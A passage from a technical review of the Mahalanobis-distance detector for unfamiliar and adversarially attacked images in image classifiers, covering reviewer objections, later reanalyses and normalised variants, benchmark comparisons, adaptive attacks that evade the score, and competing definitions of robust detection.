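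In their introduction, Lee and colleagues wrongly described the ResNet result on CIFAR-10, an AUROC of 95.8%, as a detection rate at 5% false alarms. This makes the detector sound considerably better than it was, since a detector with that AUROC can have a much lower detection rate. They also gave LID's result as 82.9% instead of 82.2%.

LID reached 98.94% against the Carlini-Wagner attack in Ma and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments, which used a shallower network. Its drop to 82.23% here fits the later finding by Lorenz and colleagues that LID does worse on larger classifiers. Some of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage may therefore come from how well it works on modern networks.

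### The reviewers' objections

In one of the three reviews that NeurIPS published of the paper by Lee and colleagues, the reviewer objected to tuning a detector on the same kind of abnormality it will have to detect. If sample images of house numbers are available, telling them from images of animals is an ordinary two-class problem that requires no theory of abnormal inputs. The reviewer wanted the whole evaluation to assume no advance knowledge of the abnormality, and thought the results of tuning on FGSM deserved more prominence.

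The same reviewer pointed out that nobody had tested the Gaussian assumption. It seemed especially doubtful in the early layers, which the detector also uses, and the paper gave no reason for assuming that all classes have the same covariance.

Lee and colleagues did offer some indirect evidence. They used the Mahalanobis distance as a classifier, assigning each image to the nearest class. With ResNet, this was slightly more accurate than softmax on CIFAR-10 (94.1% against 93.6%) and about as accurate on CIFAR-100. It was 3.6 points less accurate than softmax with DenseNet on CIFAR-100, and 5.4 points less accurate with an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet. These figures test only whether the nearest class is the right one, while a detector also needs the distance itself to be meaningful.

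Another reviewer thought the adversarial results were "unlikely to stay true for a long time", though an attacker would probably find it harder to satisfy constraints in several layers at once. The authors' white-box test produced images that looked like random noise rather than altered photographs. The remaining reviewer found the improvements surprisingly large and asked whether they came from the distance, the layers or the regression. The ablation partly answers this for one pair of datasets. After the authors replied, two of the three reviewers still asked for better-controlled experiments.

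### A single Gaussian without class labels

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) examined the shared covariance. A network's last layer takes the dot product of the features and each class's weights, so the angle of a feature vector matters more than its length. The classes therefore tend to stretch outwards from the centre, each in a different direction. The detector worked even though a single covariance matrix can't describe all of them.

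To find out why, they split the distance into separate directions. If u_i are the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions in feature space, and λ_i is the variance of the features along u_i, then the squared distance from a mean μ is

Σ_i y_i²/λ_i, where y_i = u_iᵀ(f(x) − μ).

Dividing by λ_i gives the most weight to directions in which normal features hardly vary, which is why the point (0, 2) scored 16 in the earlier example. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, nine of the 512 directions accounted for about 70% of the variance. Images of house numbers and FGSM images both varied more than normal images, even in low-variance directions.

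These directions are of little use for classification. A logistic regression using all 512 directions classified CIFAR-10 images with 94.1% accuracy. Using only the nine with the most variance gave the same accuracy, while using the other 503 gave 20.5%, about twice the accuracy of guessing. Detection showed the opposite pattern. The next table gives the AUROC for detecting house numbers with the score from the last hidden layer, without pre-processing.

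| Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Original, all 512 directions | 93.92 |
| Original, 9 directions with most variance | 88.09 |
| Original, other 503 directions | 94.05 |
| Single Gaussian, all 512 directions | 93.92 |
| Single Gaussian, other 503 directions | 93.94 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.33 |

Kamoi and Kobayashi called the "single Gaussian" the marginal Mahalanobis distance. It ignores the labels, fits one mean and one covariance matrix to all the training features, and measures how far an input lies from that mean. It matches the original's performance to two decimal places. With pre-processing and several layers added, the two scores reach 99.10% and 99.14%.

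Geometry may explain why the labels matter so little. Ten class means can differ in at most nine dimensions. If those are roughly the nine high-variance directions, the means nearly coincide in all the others, so it hardly matters which mean the detector measures from.

According to Kamoi and Kobayashi, the score's signal comes mainly from directions the classifier barely uses, in which normal images happen to stay close to the average. They concluded that researchers had misunderstood why the score works. Lee and colleagues had derived it from a classifier, as if it measured how well an input fits a class.

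The single Gaussian came within 0.8 points of the original's AUROC on OOD inputs in all 18 of Lee and colleagues' combinations when both were tuned on the test collection. It matched the original less closely on attacks. With ResNet and CIFAR-10, the AUROC for seen Carlini-Wagner images was 95.8% without labels and 95.9% with them, but with ResNet and CIFAR-100, dropping the labels reduced the AUROC on DeepFool from 85.3% to 73.5%. Class information therefore still matters for detecting some attacks.

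If the Mahalanobis score and ODIN rely on different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the regression and tested the combination on OOD datasets not used for tuning. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet tuned on house numbers, the original score detected LSUN scenes with an AUROC of 86.1%, and the combination reached 98.4%. However, the combination was less robust to unseen adversarial attacks, which is unsurprising because attackers raise softmax confidence directly.

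The same experiments support the reviewer's complaint about tuning. With ResNet and CIFAR-100, the original detector had an AUROC of 98.2% on LSUN scenes when tuned on scenes, but 43.4%, worse than chance, when tuned on house numbers. The single Gaussian had an AUROC of 76.7%, and adding ODIN lowered this to 56.4%. The original detector did much better when tuned on scenes and tested on house numbers, with an AUROC of 92.5%. For networks trained on house numbers, tuning on a different dataset from the test set barely hurt detection.

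### Where the signal lies in newer networks

How much the low-variance directions matter depends on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated this kind of analysis on large pretrained image models, with ImageNet as the normal data, recomputing the score from only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. One vision transformer did best mainly with the low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi's account predicts. Some models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions.

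Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021 for near-OOD inputs. It subtracts the single-Gaussian distance from the distance to each class. In directions where the class means coincide, the two distances are almost equal and cancel, so the result depends mostly on directions that distinguish the classes. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative distance beat the original in most settings, especially for models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. This finding also complicates the account, because if all the useful signal lay in directions that don't distinguish the classes, the subtraction would have removed it.

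### Testing and repairing the Gaussian assumption

In recent papers, "the Mahalanobis detector" usually refers to a simpler method than the 2018 algorithm. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, noted that researchers had moved to using only the last hidden layer, and their version also leaves out the pre-processing and the regression. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines the score the same way. This version needs no abnormal examples, which answers the reviewer's objection, but it lacks the techniques that had raised the detection rate from 54.5% to 96.4%. The later papers also treat it as an OOD detector, and their main comparisons include no attacked images.

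Müller and Hein carried out the test that the reviewers had missed. They began with a puzzling difference between two ImageNet classifiers. A SwinV2 transformer was 87.1% accurate, but the Mahalanobis score caught only 41.8% of the unfamiliar images in the NINCO collection at 5% false alarms. The score caught 68.7% with a less accurate model, a vision transformer trained with a recipe called augreg that was 84.5% accurate.

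If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths should be almost equal, because the squared length is a sum over about a thousand dimensions and the variations largely average out. In the SwinV2 model, the lengths varied widely within and between classes, and extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian. Müller and Hein then measured how far each class's variance departed from the shared variance. Their deviation score was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for the augreg model, whose features roughly fit a Gaussian model.

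Using a shared variance can make the detector rank inputs wrongly. Suppose two equally common classes in one dimension have variances of 9 and 1, so the shared variance is 5. An input 6 units from the mean of the wide class is only two standard deviations out, but its squared distance is 36/5 = 7.2. An input 4 units from the mean of the narrow class is four standard deviations out, but its squared distance is only 16/5 = 3.2. The detector therefore rates the second input as more normal, even though it is more unusual for its class.

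The SwinV2 detector tended to classify inputs with long feature vectors as abnormal and inputs with short ones as normal, whether or not they belonged to ImageNet. This explains why earlier researchers found that the score sometimes failed to flag simple synthetic pictures, such as a uniformly black image, which tend to produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors.

To fix this, Müller and Hein divided every feature vector by its length, keeping only its direction, before fitting the means and the covariance. They did the same with each new input. For SwinV2, the deviation score fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the detection rate on NINCO rose from 41.8% to 68.7%, matching the augreg model. The original score had failed on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic image, accepting at least 10% of the images of each kind, while the normalised score failed on none.

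The new version, Mahalanobis++, raised the average detection rate from 57.5% to 65.1% across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets. Softmax confidence averaged 47.3%. Detection improved for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were augreg models, whose feature lengths were already well behaved.

Janiak and colleagues made the amount of normalisation adjustable by dividing each feature vector z by ‖z‖^β. Setting β = 0 gives the original score, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, vectors of lengths 4 and 16 shrink to lengths 2 and 4, so their lengths still differ, but by less. The best β varied with the model and the dataset.

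They chose β using only normal data. For each candidate value, they estimated the average LID of the features and how steeply the within-class variance declines from one direction to the next. A lower product of the two tended to go with better detection, so they picked the β with the lowest product. This typically worked better than fixing β at 0 or 1. Here, the LID of normal data is used to predict how well another detector will work, not to flag individual images as abnormal.

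### Standing on OOD benchmarks

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) takes the variance of an image's distances to the classes, multiplies it by a small constant α, and adds it to the Mahalanobis++ score. A normal image should be close to one class and far from the others, so its distances should vary a lot. Suppose a normal image has squared distances of 4, 12, 12 and 12 from four classes, and an OOD image has 4, 6, 7 and 7. The nearest distance is the same, but the variance is 12 for the normal image and 1.5 for the OOD image. The variance is a poor detector by itself, with an average AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet, but adding it to the score improved detection.

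Kim and Yoon justified the new term with neural collapse, a pattern researchers observed late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the means spread out until they are all equally far apart. A thousand means can be equally far apart only in a space of at least 999 dimensions. The vision transformer in their tests has 768, and MahaVar improved its AUROC by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the other two networks.

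They compared detectors following the rules of OpenOOD v1.5, a shared benchmark that tests each detector on several near-OOD and far-OOD collections. The table shows averages over these collections and, for ImageNet, also over three networks. The energy score combines all the logits into one number. KNN uses the distance to a nearby training image in the last hidden layer. ViM combines the logits with the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. Kamoi and Kobayashi had already described the signal in that part.

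| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, detected (%) | CIFAR-100, AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100, detected (%) | ImageNet, AUROC (%) | ImageNet, detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.9 | 48.7 | 78.7 | 20.1 | 80.8 | 33.6 |
| Energy | 90.1 | 60.2 | 80.3 | 21.7 | 73.6 | 29.8 |
| KNN | 91.8 | 54.3 | 78.4 | 21.3 | 83.4 | 36.9 |
| ViM | 90.1 | 42.5 | 79.2 | 22.1 | 85.9 | 45.3 |
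| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 88.1 | 33.5 | 66.9 | 9.3 | 80.2 | 37.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8 | 50.4 | 82.8 | 29.7 | 87.8 | 52.6 |
| MahaVar | 91.1 | 54.4 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 88.6 | 55.3 |

The simplified original score now has a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 it detects 9.3% of OOD images, whereas Lee and colleagues reported more than 90% with ResNet. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one came from the full algorithm, tuned on samples of each OOD collection, while the newer one comes from a smaller ResNet and a test that includes near-OOD images. But the gap shows that the distance alone accounts for little of the 2018 performance.

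The normalised versions are among the best OOD detectors in these tests. MahaVar leads on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 KNN has a higher AUROC and the energy score catches more images. MahaVar also partly reintroduces the old tuning problem, because Kim and Yoon used OOD validation images to choose α. For ImageNet, these images came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test collections.

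The ImageNet averages combine very different results from different collections. At a 5% false-alarm rate, MahaVar catches 84% of the images from iNaturalist, a far-OOD collection, but only 24% of those from SSB-Hard, the harder of the two near-OOD collections. The original score catches 52% and 15%, respectively.

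## Attacks aimed at the Mahalanobis score

So far, none of the images scored by the Mahalanobis detector came from someone trying to get past it. Lee and colleagues did run one such test, in an appendix. They assumed an attacker who knows the classifier, the class means and the covariance matrix, and who searches for an image x_g whose features lie as close as possible to the mean of a chosen class c:

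minimise (f(x_g) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x_g) − μ_c).

The resulting images looked like random noise, and Lee and colleagues called them "garbage images". Their classifier, a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, still assigned them to the chosen class. They ran the search once using only the last hidden layer and once using the end of every residual block, the layers that the full detector scores. Both times, the Mahalanobis detector separated garbage images from CIFAR-10 test images better than softmax confidence, ODIN or LID did. They reported these results in charts, with no figures in the text, and concluded that their method is robust to such attacks.

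### Why garbage images are a different test

An attacker who alters a real photograph has to find a small change that both produces a wrong label and passes the detector. The search for garbage images didn't start from a photograph or limit the change, and its objective had no term for the label. A detector that rejects noise may still accept a slightly altered photo of a dog that the classifier calls a cat, because the photo's features were normal before the change.

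The result is also suspicious because a good search with no limit on the change to the input should have succeeded. Athalye and colleagues made the same point about LID.

The detector's input pre-processing, which slightly changes the pixels, may explain this result. The change can raise an ordinary image's score a lot, but a garbage image is already near a minimum of the distance, so the change may raise its score only a little or even move it past the minimum. Lee and colleagues found pre-processing very useful for detecting these images, but their objective did not include it, and an attacker who knows about it can account for it in the search.

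### Adding the distance to the attacker's objective

Attackers can treat the Mahalanobis distance much like the classification loss, because they can differentiate both with respect to the pixels. If d(x) is the squared distance from the features of x to a class mean μ, its gradient is

∇d(x) = 2 J(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ),

where J(x) contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel. Standard software for training networks computes this product automatically. The 2018 detector computes it too, since its nudge is one step against this gradient. An attacker can simply repeat the step while also pushing the label towards a wrong class t:

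minimise L(x′, t) + λ·d(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the classification loss for the wrong label, and the weight λ controls how much of the attack's success the attacker will give up for a lower distance. Suppose that the detector flags squared distances above 10 and that the search can reach three altered images within the limit:

| Altered image | Probability of wrong label | L | d | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 1 |
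|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.01 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 50.01 |
| B | 90% | 0.11 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 8.11 |
| C | 5% | 3.00 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 5.00 |

With λ = 0, the search picks A, which fools the classifier but is flagged by the detector. With λ = 1, it picks C, which passes the detector but probably keeps its correct label. Only B both fools the classifier and passes the detector, and the search finds it at λ = 0.01. Attackers can try many weights, but none will work if the limit ε rules out every image that meets both conditions.

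The two goals conflict less than one might expect. Assigning an image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as softmax on CIFAR-10, so moving the features towards the cat mean will usually produce the label "cat". If Kamoi and Kobayashi are right that the score's signal comes mainly from directions the classifier barely uses, an attacker may also be able to correct the features in those directions without changing the label.

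*A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) added a closely related penalty to existing attacks on medical images and concluded that it exposed the limits of detecting medical attacks in feature space. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), the attacker models the target class's features with a mixture of Gaussians and adds the log-likelihood under one of them, in every layer, to the objective of a BIM attack. Raising the likelihood under a Gaussian lowers the Mahalanobis distance to its mean. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 1/256 of the full range, about one step in an 8-bit image.

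### Moving an image towards a real one

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, attacked LID and the Mahalanobis detector while testing their own detector, the Neighbor Context Encoder (NCE). NCE finds an image's 50 nearest neighbours in several layers and records each neighbour's distance, label and rank. A small Transformer, trained on clean, noisy and attacked images, takes these records and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. On attacks seen in training, NCE usually beat both older methods. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 with a ShuffleNet classifier, its AUROC was 82.9%, versus 72.6% for LID and 62.2% for the Mahalanobis detector. With a ResNet, it was almost level with the Mahalanobis detector.

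Mao and colleagues reported fooling LID and the Mahalanobis detector by adding their scores to the attack's objective, but gave no success rates. NCE takes a discrete list of neighbours as input, which provides no convenient gradient, so they chose the nearest clean image with a different label and moved the attacked image towards it in feature space. This second attack fooled NCE in 16% of cases, LID in up to 72% and the Mahalanobis detector in up to 80%.

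Because the guide image is an ordinary member of its class, an attacked image whose features are close enough to the guide's should get both the wrong label and a small Mahalanobis distance.

Mao and colleagues attributed the older detectors' weakness to their being differentiable. Their results are weak evidence for this, because the attack that produced the 72% and 80% did not follow the gradient of either score. The 16% for NCE may also be too low, since DkNN looked strong against a similar guide-image attack by Papernot and McDaniel until Sitawarin and Wagner attacked it using a smoothed neighbour count. Mao and colleagues gave neither the false-alarm rates nor the size of the changes for this test, so the 80% is hard to compare with results from other attacks.

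### Matching natural features in every layer

*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) introduces the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA), designed to work against many detectors without being customised for each. SIA alters 250 images together so that their features follow the same distribution as those of natural images.

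The attack measures the difference between two sets of features with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel function gives any two feature vectors a similarity between 0 and 1. The squared MMD is the average similarity within one set, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between the two sets. If the average is 0.6 within each set and 0.2 between them, the squared MMD is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the average between the sets is also 0.6, the squared MMD is zero.

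If X′ is the set of attacked images and X_g is a set of natural images that the classifier assigns to the target labels, the attack minimises

γ Σ_i MMD_i(X_g, X′) + Σ_j L(x′_j, t_j).

The first sum is over the layers and the second is over the images, and γ has the same role as λ above. Kaya and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect of γ. The last column gives the detection rate of SAMMD, a detector that inspects a whole set of images at once.

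| Weight γ | Images given the target label (%) | Sets of 300 images detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 32 | 97 | 6 |
| 128 | 58 | 0.3 |

At γ = 32, the attack's success rate falls by three points, and SAMMD has almost nothing to detect, given the test's nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

Kaya and colleagues had first tried matching only one layer. When they matched the last hidden layer, SAMMD, which uses that layer, detected 1% of sets of 100 images. Similar tests on earlier layers, up to the 14th of 17, still detected 80% to 100%. When they matched only the 5th layer, the test on that layer detected 3% of sets, and the test on the 14th detected 100%.

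Different layers arrange images differently. Kaya and colleagues ranked pictures of horses by their distance from pictures of ships in each layer. The rankings in layers 2 and 5 had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with only 0.16 for layers 2 and 14. An attacked image that copies one guide image may therefore be close to it in one layer and far from it in another. SIA avoids this problem by letting an attacked image resemble different natural images in different layers. One attacked image of a candle, which the classifier labelled a bow tie, was closest to an orange in layer 7, a lampshade in layer 12 and a bow tie in layer 17. When SIA matched every layer, no single layer's test detected more than 3% of sets of 100 images.

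They then tried the same attacked images on four detectors that judge one image at a time:

- Density is the kernel density score of Feinman and colleagues.
- I-Defender fits a mixture of Gaussians to each class in the last hidden layer.
- Odds checks how the logits respond to random noise.
- JTLA combines nearest-neighbour statistics from all layers.

The table gives the false-alarm rate that each detector needs to catch 95% of attacked images. A detector that guesses at random needs 95%.

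| Detector | PGD (%) | SIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 40 | 95 |
| I-Defender | 34 | 92 |
| Odds | 56 | 88 |
| JTLA | 83 | 90 |

JTLA had little to lose, since it was already close to guessing on PGD. The other three went from limited usefulness to almost none.

SIA also worked on OOD inputs. Kaya and colleagues changed images of house numbers by at most 0.01 per pixel value to make their features match those of CIFAR-10 images. They tested the altered images on ReAct, an OOD detector that caps large activations before computing the energy score. With its threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, ReAct accepted 19% of the house numbers before the attack and 95% afterwards.

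SIA was not tested against the Mahalanobis score. I-Defender is the most similar detector in the table, and its failure suggests that the Mahalanobis score would do badly too. However, SIA's kernel uses ordinary distances between feature vectors, and small deviations in low-variance directions hardly affect those distances. The Mahalanobis score gives those directions the most weight, so it might still catch deviations that SIA does not remove.

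### Heavily altered images that keep their label

Borji attacked the Mahalanobis score itself in 2026, but with an unusual kind of image. His attack keeps the correct label y while changing the picture by at least a set amount:

minimise L(x′, y) + λ·d(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε.

In the main test, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the changes had an L2 length of about 12, which means a typical change to each pixel value of about a fifth of the full range. SIA's limit of 0.03 allows an L2 length of at most 1.7 on images of this size. In a small pilot, five volunteers recognised only 9% of images altered this much by a version of the attack without the distance penalty.

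Borji fitted one Mahalanobis detector for the attack to target and another on separate data. He set both thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate on held-out images.

| Weight λ | Label kept (%) | Flagged by targeted detector (%) | Flagged by separate detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

With even the smallest penalty, the attack evaded both detectors completely, and it lost almost no effectiveness until λ exceeded 0.02. When the attack targeted only the last hidden layer, a detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images, but including both layers in the objective reduced this to zero. Detectors with a separate covariance matrix for each class did no better once their thresholds were properly set. A nearest-neighbour detector based on the angle between feature vectors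 flagged none of these images, even without the penalty.

On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 43% of the images before the attacker added the penalty, and none or almost none afterwards. The trade-off was steeper on this model, with 66% of labels kept at λ = 0.02.

These images make a classifier confident about a picture that people can't recognise, whereas a small perturbation gives a recognisable picture the wrong label. Borji's attacker also has an easier task, because the original image already has the right label and usually a low distance. The attack only has to preserve both, and it can change the pixels by any amount. An ordinary attacker has to move the features from one class to another with changes too small to notice. The fall from 100% to 0% therefore doesn't show how often a slightly altered photograph could evade the detector.

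It is more relevant to Lee and colleagues' garbage images, which also looked like noise and had features close to a class mean. Borji's images escaped detection completely, but his detectors scored one layer at a time, without the nudge or the regression, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

### What defenders can reply

Lee and colleagues objected that an attacker needs information about the training data to know the class means and covariance, an assumption they called "not mild". The attack on Borji's second detector largely overcomes this objection, because it succeeded without using that detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner had evaded kernel density detection in much the same way, using only 5% of the training images. Borji concluded that attackers need only know that a defender is using a feature-distance detector. But his two detectors used features from the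 same classifier, so the attacker still needed access to that classifier.

Keeping the classifier secret gives more protection. When Kaya and colleagues made adversarial images using one ResNet-50 and tested them on another, the attack succeeded 46% of the time. The best single-layer test detected 84% of sets of 100 images, compared with 3% when the attacker knew the network. But it detected only 19% of sets of 50, and a defender may not have even 50 attacked images to inspect together.

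Defenders can also argue that evasion forces attackers to make larger, more visible changes. Evading kernel density on MNIST nearly doubled the change needed. The increase was smaller for SIA, which reached 97% success with a limit of 0.03, while plain PGD succeeded almost every time at 0.02. Kaya and colleagues also attacked a network trained on adversarial examples. At a limit of 0.03, only 42% of the attacks succeeded, and SAMMD detected 37% of sets of 300. Raising the limit to 0.07 increased success to 82% and detection to 46%. The more robust classifier therefore forced larger changes, but more than half of the sets still passed.

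The extra constraint hinders attackers more when they can change only a small part of the image. *ODDR* (2023) describes a defence against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns placed on part of an image. Fragments of an ordinary patch have much larger Mahalanobis distances than the rest of the image. Patches constrained to match clean fragments no longer stood out, but they also failed to reduce the classifier's accuracy. An attacker who can change every pixel has many more ways to fool the classifier while evading detection.

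*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) found that, even with a large vision transformer, a small change to a CIFAR-100 image raised its OOD score from about 1,000, typical of familiar images, to about 2,800, well into the range of unfamiliar ones. Ensembles of several detectors and the relative Mahalanobis distance helped most against such attacks, but the paper still describes the best systems as severely vulnerable.

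Another option is to make the score random or hard to differentiate. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which studies medical scans, describes the Mahalanobis detector as vulnerable to adaptive attacks. It proposes adding random noise to an image and checking whether the prediction changes, and argues that evading this check is as hard as making an attack that survives noise.

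Carlini and Wagner evaded detection based on dropout uncertainty, though they needed larger changes to the input. SIA weakened the noise-based Odds detector without adjusting for noise. DkNN's neighbour count has no useful gradient, but attackers soon got around this with a smooth substitute. Nobody had tried a smooth substitute on NCE when Mao and colleagues reported their 16%.

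## Later detectors tested on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have tested few of the newer OOD detectors on attacked images, even those from oblivious attacks. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) examined 16 post-hoc detectors, which work on an already trained classifier without retraining it. Their overview of the original papers lists adversarial examples among the test data for only the Mahalanobis detector, so they ran the missing tests themselves.

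### Sixteen detectors against four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues added attacks to the OpenOOD benchmark. Their main targets were ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They used DeepFool, and they used FGSM and PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. The fourth attack, masked PGD, visibly changes only one randomly placed square, with no limit on how much the pixels inside it can change. The square measures 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR images and 60 by 60 on ImageNet.

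PGD and DeepFool changed the classifier's predicted label for nearly every input. On CIFAR-10, FGSM changed 59% of the labels and masked PGD changed 68%. All four attacks were oblivious, meaning that they did not take the detectors into account. The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors, including the relative Mahalanobis distance.

| Data and attack | Softmax (%) | Nearest neighbour (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | Relative Mahalanobis (%) |
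|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 43.62 | 69.18 | 84.48 | 82.70 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 81.14 | 82.08 | 79.22 | 80.66 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 86.85 | 85.84 | 79.60 | 85.75 |
| CIFAR-10, masked PGD | 74.68 | 75.02 | 69.86 | 75.84 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 27.04 | 43.07 | 84.18 | 77.08 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 85.08 | 84.69 | 51.31 | 79.46 |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 65.92 | 63.06 | 52.53 | 80.96 |
| CIFAR-100, masked PGD | 66.23 | 64.03 | 50.63 | 74.74 |
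| ImageNet, PGD | 4.08 | 55.74 | 99.95 | 95.23 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 70.45 | 68.43 | 52.93 | 73.33 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 60.76 | 58.09 | 49.18 | 65.11 |
| ImageNet, masked PGD | 22.21 | 48.40 | 89.98 | 50.99 |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of the 16 detectors against PGD on all three datasets, and the relative Mahalanobis score came second each time. The nearest-neighbour score came third or fourth. On ImageNet, 12 of the 16 detectors, including SCALE, the newest, at 0.2%, had an AUROC of 5.2% or less, so they almost always ranked an attacked image as more normal than a clean one.

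Treating high confidence as the warning sign would raise the softmax baseline's 4% to 96%, but the reversed score would do worse than chance on DeepFool images, which lie near the decision boundary, and on most unfamiliar images.

The Mahalanobis score has a similar problem. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was the worst of the 16 detectors against FGSM and DeepFool, with results close to chance. Lorenz and colleagues wrote that only this score and its relative version could partly detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on ImageNet. Their results support this for PGD, but every other detector beat the original score on FGSM, and the relative version was barely above chance on masked PGD.

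The relative version was still the most consistent, since it was the only detector that beat chance in all 12 combinations of these datasets and attacks. But even the best detectors missed many attacks. At a 5% false alarm rate on CIFAR-10, the highest detection rates were 52% for PGD, 45% for FGSM, 61% for DeepFool and 24% for masked PGD. These rates came from three different detectors.

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that detectors do well on either attacked images or natural shifts, but rarely on both. The Mahalanobis score fits this pattern on CIFAR-100, where it was the best detector of PGD images but had the lowest AUROC on unfamiliar images among the seven detectors in Kim and Yoon's comparison.

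### Levels of testing

Lorenz and colleagues also tried to define adversarial examples more precisely, using Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Under their definition, an attack preserves what the image shows but changes the classifier's heat map. This doesn't separate attacks from harmless changes very well. The DeepFool attack left many heat maps almost the same, and because the definition sets no minimum difference, ordinary noise would probably satisfy it too.

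Their proposal for evaluating detectors is more useful. It has four levels:

1. Test the detector against strong attacks, with settings that don't weaken them. They advise against FGSM because it takes only one step.
2. Use other networks and datasets besides a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, preferably ImageNet.
3. Develop a way to counter the attack, bearing in mind that attackers can approximate gradients that a defence tries to hide.
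4. Use adaptive attacks strong enough to make the detector fail, or alter unfamiliar images until the detector accepts them.

They want every new OOD detector to be tested against at least the first level. They included the fourth for completeness but don't regard it as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. Their own experiments cover the first two levels, so the Mahalanobis score's success against PGD is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who targets it. Borji's adaptive attack cut the score's detection rate from 100% to zero, though on heavily altered images.

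The fourth level matters more for a detector meant to stop attackers. The LID detector did well against several strong attacks, but Athalye and colleagues later evaded it just by raising the attack confidence.

### Should a detector accept an attacked cat?

When a detector flags an attacked image of a cat, Lorenz and colleagues count it as a success. Other researchers count it as a false alarm, because the image still shows a cat and the classifier was trained on cats.

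Karunanayake and colleagues set out the two goals formally. Let f(x) be the classifier's label, and let g(x) be 1 if the detector accepts x as familiar and 0 if it rejects it. Robust OOD detection requires that, for every change δ within the allowed limit,

g(x + δ) = 1 if x is familiar, and 0 if it is not.

The detector must therefore accept an attacked image of a cat as familiar and flag an attacked image of a house number as unfamiliar. Unified robustness requires the classifier f to keep its label under attack, so that f(x + δ) = f(x), and the detector g to be correct on unaltered inputs. Karunanayake and colleagues also use the term for methods that detect adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs in the same way. The Mahalanobis detector is one of these, although Lee and colleagues fitted its parameters separately for each kind of input.

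Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 cat images that an attacker has altered. That is a 90% detection rate if the goal is to detect attacks, but a 90% false-alarm rate if the goal is robust OOD detection. Under either goal, the detector should reject an unfamiliar image that an attacker has altered to look familiar.

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that treating attacked familiar images as OOD raises needless alarms. This is a good argument if the classifier still recognises an attacked image of a cat as a cat, as it may after training on attacked images. But if it labels the cat a dog, accepting the image gives the user the wrong label. A system with an ordinary classifier therefore needs a way to flag attacks, even if a robust OOD detector correctly reports that the image shows a familiar class. Some methods,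 such as p-DkNN, instead abstain whenever they lack enough evidence for a label, whatever the reason.

### Training for robust OOD detection

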